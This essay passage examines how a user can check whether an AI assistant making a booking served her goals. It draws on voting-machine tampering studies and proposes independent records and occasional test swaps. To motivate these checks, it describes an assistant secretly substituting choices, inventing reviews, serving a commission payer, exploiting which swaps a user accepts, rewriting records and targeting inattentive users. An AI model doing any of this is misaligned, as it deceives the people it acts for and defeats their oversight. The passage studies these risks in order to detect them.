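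A better way to find out whose goals determined the choice is to ask what would have happened if Marta had wanted something else. When the assistant secretly substitutes the flat, she gets it whether or not she asked for it, so her wishes make no difference.

Open persuasion differs from a secret swap. If the assistant tells her that the flat is closer to the station and asks whether she would like to change, she can say no and get the cottage. The decision is hers even if the assistant's argument changed her mind. If the assistant invents bad reviews of the cottage, she still makes the choice, but the false information makes the case much more like a secret swap.

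Authorised delegation is different again. If Marta says "Find me somewhere quiet for under £600", she doesn't choose the flat, but her instructions determine which places are acceptable. The assistant serves her goals if it picks the flat because it is the quietest. If it picks the flat because the owner pays a commission, it is using someone else's goal to choose between places that meet her terms, and she may never find out.

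Marta could be equally pleased in all of these cases. A right to reject the result would not show whose goals determined it either, because she can reject only what she notices. An assistant that learned which swaps she usually accepts could pursue another goal through those swaps, while her occasional refusals made her look in control. The same would apply to someone approving proposals from an implant. These are inferences, since no experiment here tested such an assistant or implant.

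### Comparing the outcome with the choice

A better check compares the outcome with a record of what the person decided. The closest trials come from American elections, where ballot-marking devices let people vote on a touch screen and then print a paper ballot. A hacked machine could print a different vote, so security depends partly on voters reading the printed ballot.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling stations in two public libraries in Michigan and altered one vote on the printed ballot of each of the 241 participants. Some participants received a written list of candidates to vote for, which they could compare with the printout.

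| Help for the voter | People | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign telling voters to check the ballot | 30 | 6.7% |
| A poll worker asks whether they have reviewed each selection | 31 | 12.9% |
| A written list and a reminder that the paper is the official record | 13 | 38.5% |
| A written list and the question about reviewing each selection | 21 | 85.7% |

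The sign didn't help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. The list and the direct question worked best together, although only 21 people received both. Of the 44 people who mentioned an altered ballot in the survey afterwards, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves, much as people in Tübingen blamed their own key presses.

People do even better when checking is their task. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, gave 64 people a list of candidates, had them vote, and told them to look for differences on the printout. The participants were right on 99.7% of 1,440 contests, missing three altered votes and wrongly marking one correct vote. Most of those contests had not been altered. If the groups were of equal size, there were 224 altered votes, and people caught almost 99% of them.

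Checking a ballot carefully took people an average of 57 seconds when it had five contests and almost four minutes when it had 40. Few voters take that long in practice. Appel's *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* describes a study of a real polling place by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks, in which half of the voters didn't inspect their ballots. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at ballots with 18 contests. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), 19 of the 25 people who examined the printout found at least one error, but most participants never examined it.

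An assistant could make the comparison easier by showing "You asked for the lake cottage" next to "Booked: old town flat" and requiring the user to answer before it pays. This would probably work well for names, dates and prices, but less well for a letter whose tone has changed. It couldn't reveal that the assistant had shifted the user's opinion before the user wrote anything down. No published trial appears to have tested this check with an AI assistant that acts for people.

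### Writing the choice down first

In both ballot experiments that used lists, the researchers decided whom people should vote for. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that a sample ballot filled in by the voter could serve the same purpose, but they didn't test one. The voter's own list should be at least as useful for comparison, since it records choices they made themselves.

Writing down reasons as well might help people spot a letter or plan that technically follows their choice but defeats its purpose. Some of the language models that Wu tested were also much worse at rejecting a false choice when they had no earlier reasons to consult. But giving reasons can change what people think. In a 1993 experiment, Dolores Kraft and Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote the stocking study, asked people to list reasons why their romantic relationship was going well or badly, and their opinions of the relationship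 then shifted. So it seems safer to write down the choice before the reasons, though no study here tested whether people who do this catch more swaps.

### Keeping the record out of the assistant's reach

A record is of little use if the assistant can rewrite it. In the Michigan experiment, the touch screen showed voters an accurate summary of their choices, and the machine altered the vote only when it printed the ballot, so anyone who checked only the screen would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the paper ballots with the final count would not have exposed the change either, because the ballots were already wrong.

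The written list worked as a check because it stayed in the voter's hand. For someone using an assistant, the equivalent might be a note on paper, an email to a friend or a log kept by another company. The ballot experiments did not compare records the machine controlled with records it didn't, so they don't show how much protection an independent record adds.

Outside records could also reveal a pattern that no single user would see. Bernhard and colleagues imagine an election with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. If voters corrected 20% of the altered ballots, altering enough to change the result would produce only 1.25 complaints per polling place on average. If they corrected 80%, it would produce 20, which might prompt an investigation. Complaints about an assistant could reveal such a pattern only if someone other than the assistant collected and compared them.

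### Occasional test swaps

Test swaps would measure how reliable a particular person's approval is. An independent tester would occasionally show a user a wrong booking, record whether she objected, and correct it before it took effect. Researchers have made such swaps in experiments, including the ballot trials, but no published study appears to have used them as a routine check on people working with an AI.

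How much a person's approval shows depends heavily on how likely they were to object to a substituted decision. If nobody objects to a correct ballot, silence from a Michigan voter who had no help should lower the estimated probability of tampering only from 10% to about 9.4%. Silence from a voter who had the list and was asked the direct question should lower it to about 1.6%.

Test swaps deceive the user, and a choice falsely attributed to her can shift her preferences, so the tester should reveal each swap at once. The results would also show which users rarely notice a substitution. Bernhard and colleagues warn that a hacked voting machine could concentrate on voters who seem less careful, and an assistant with access to the test results could target inattentive users in the same way.
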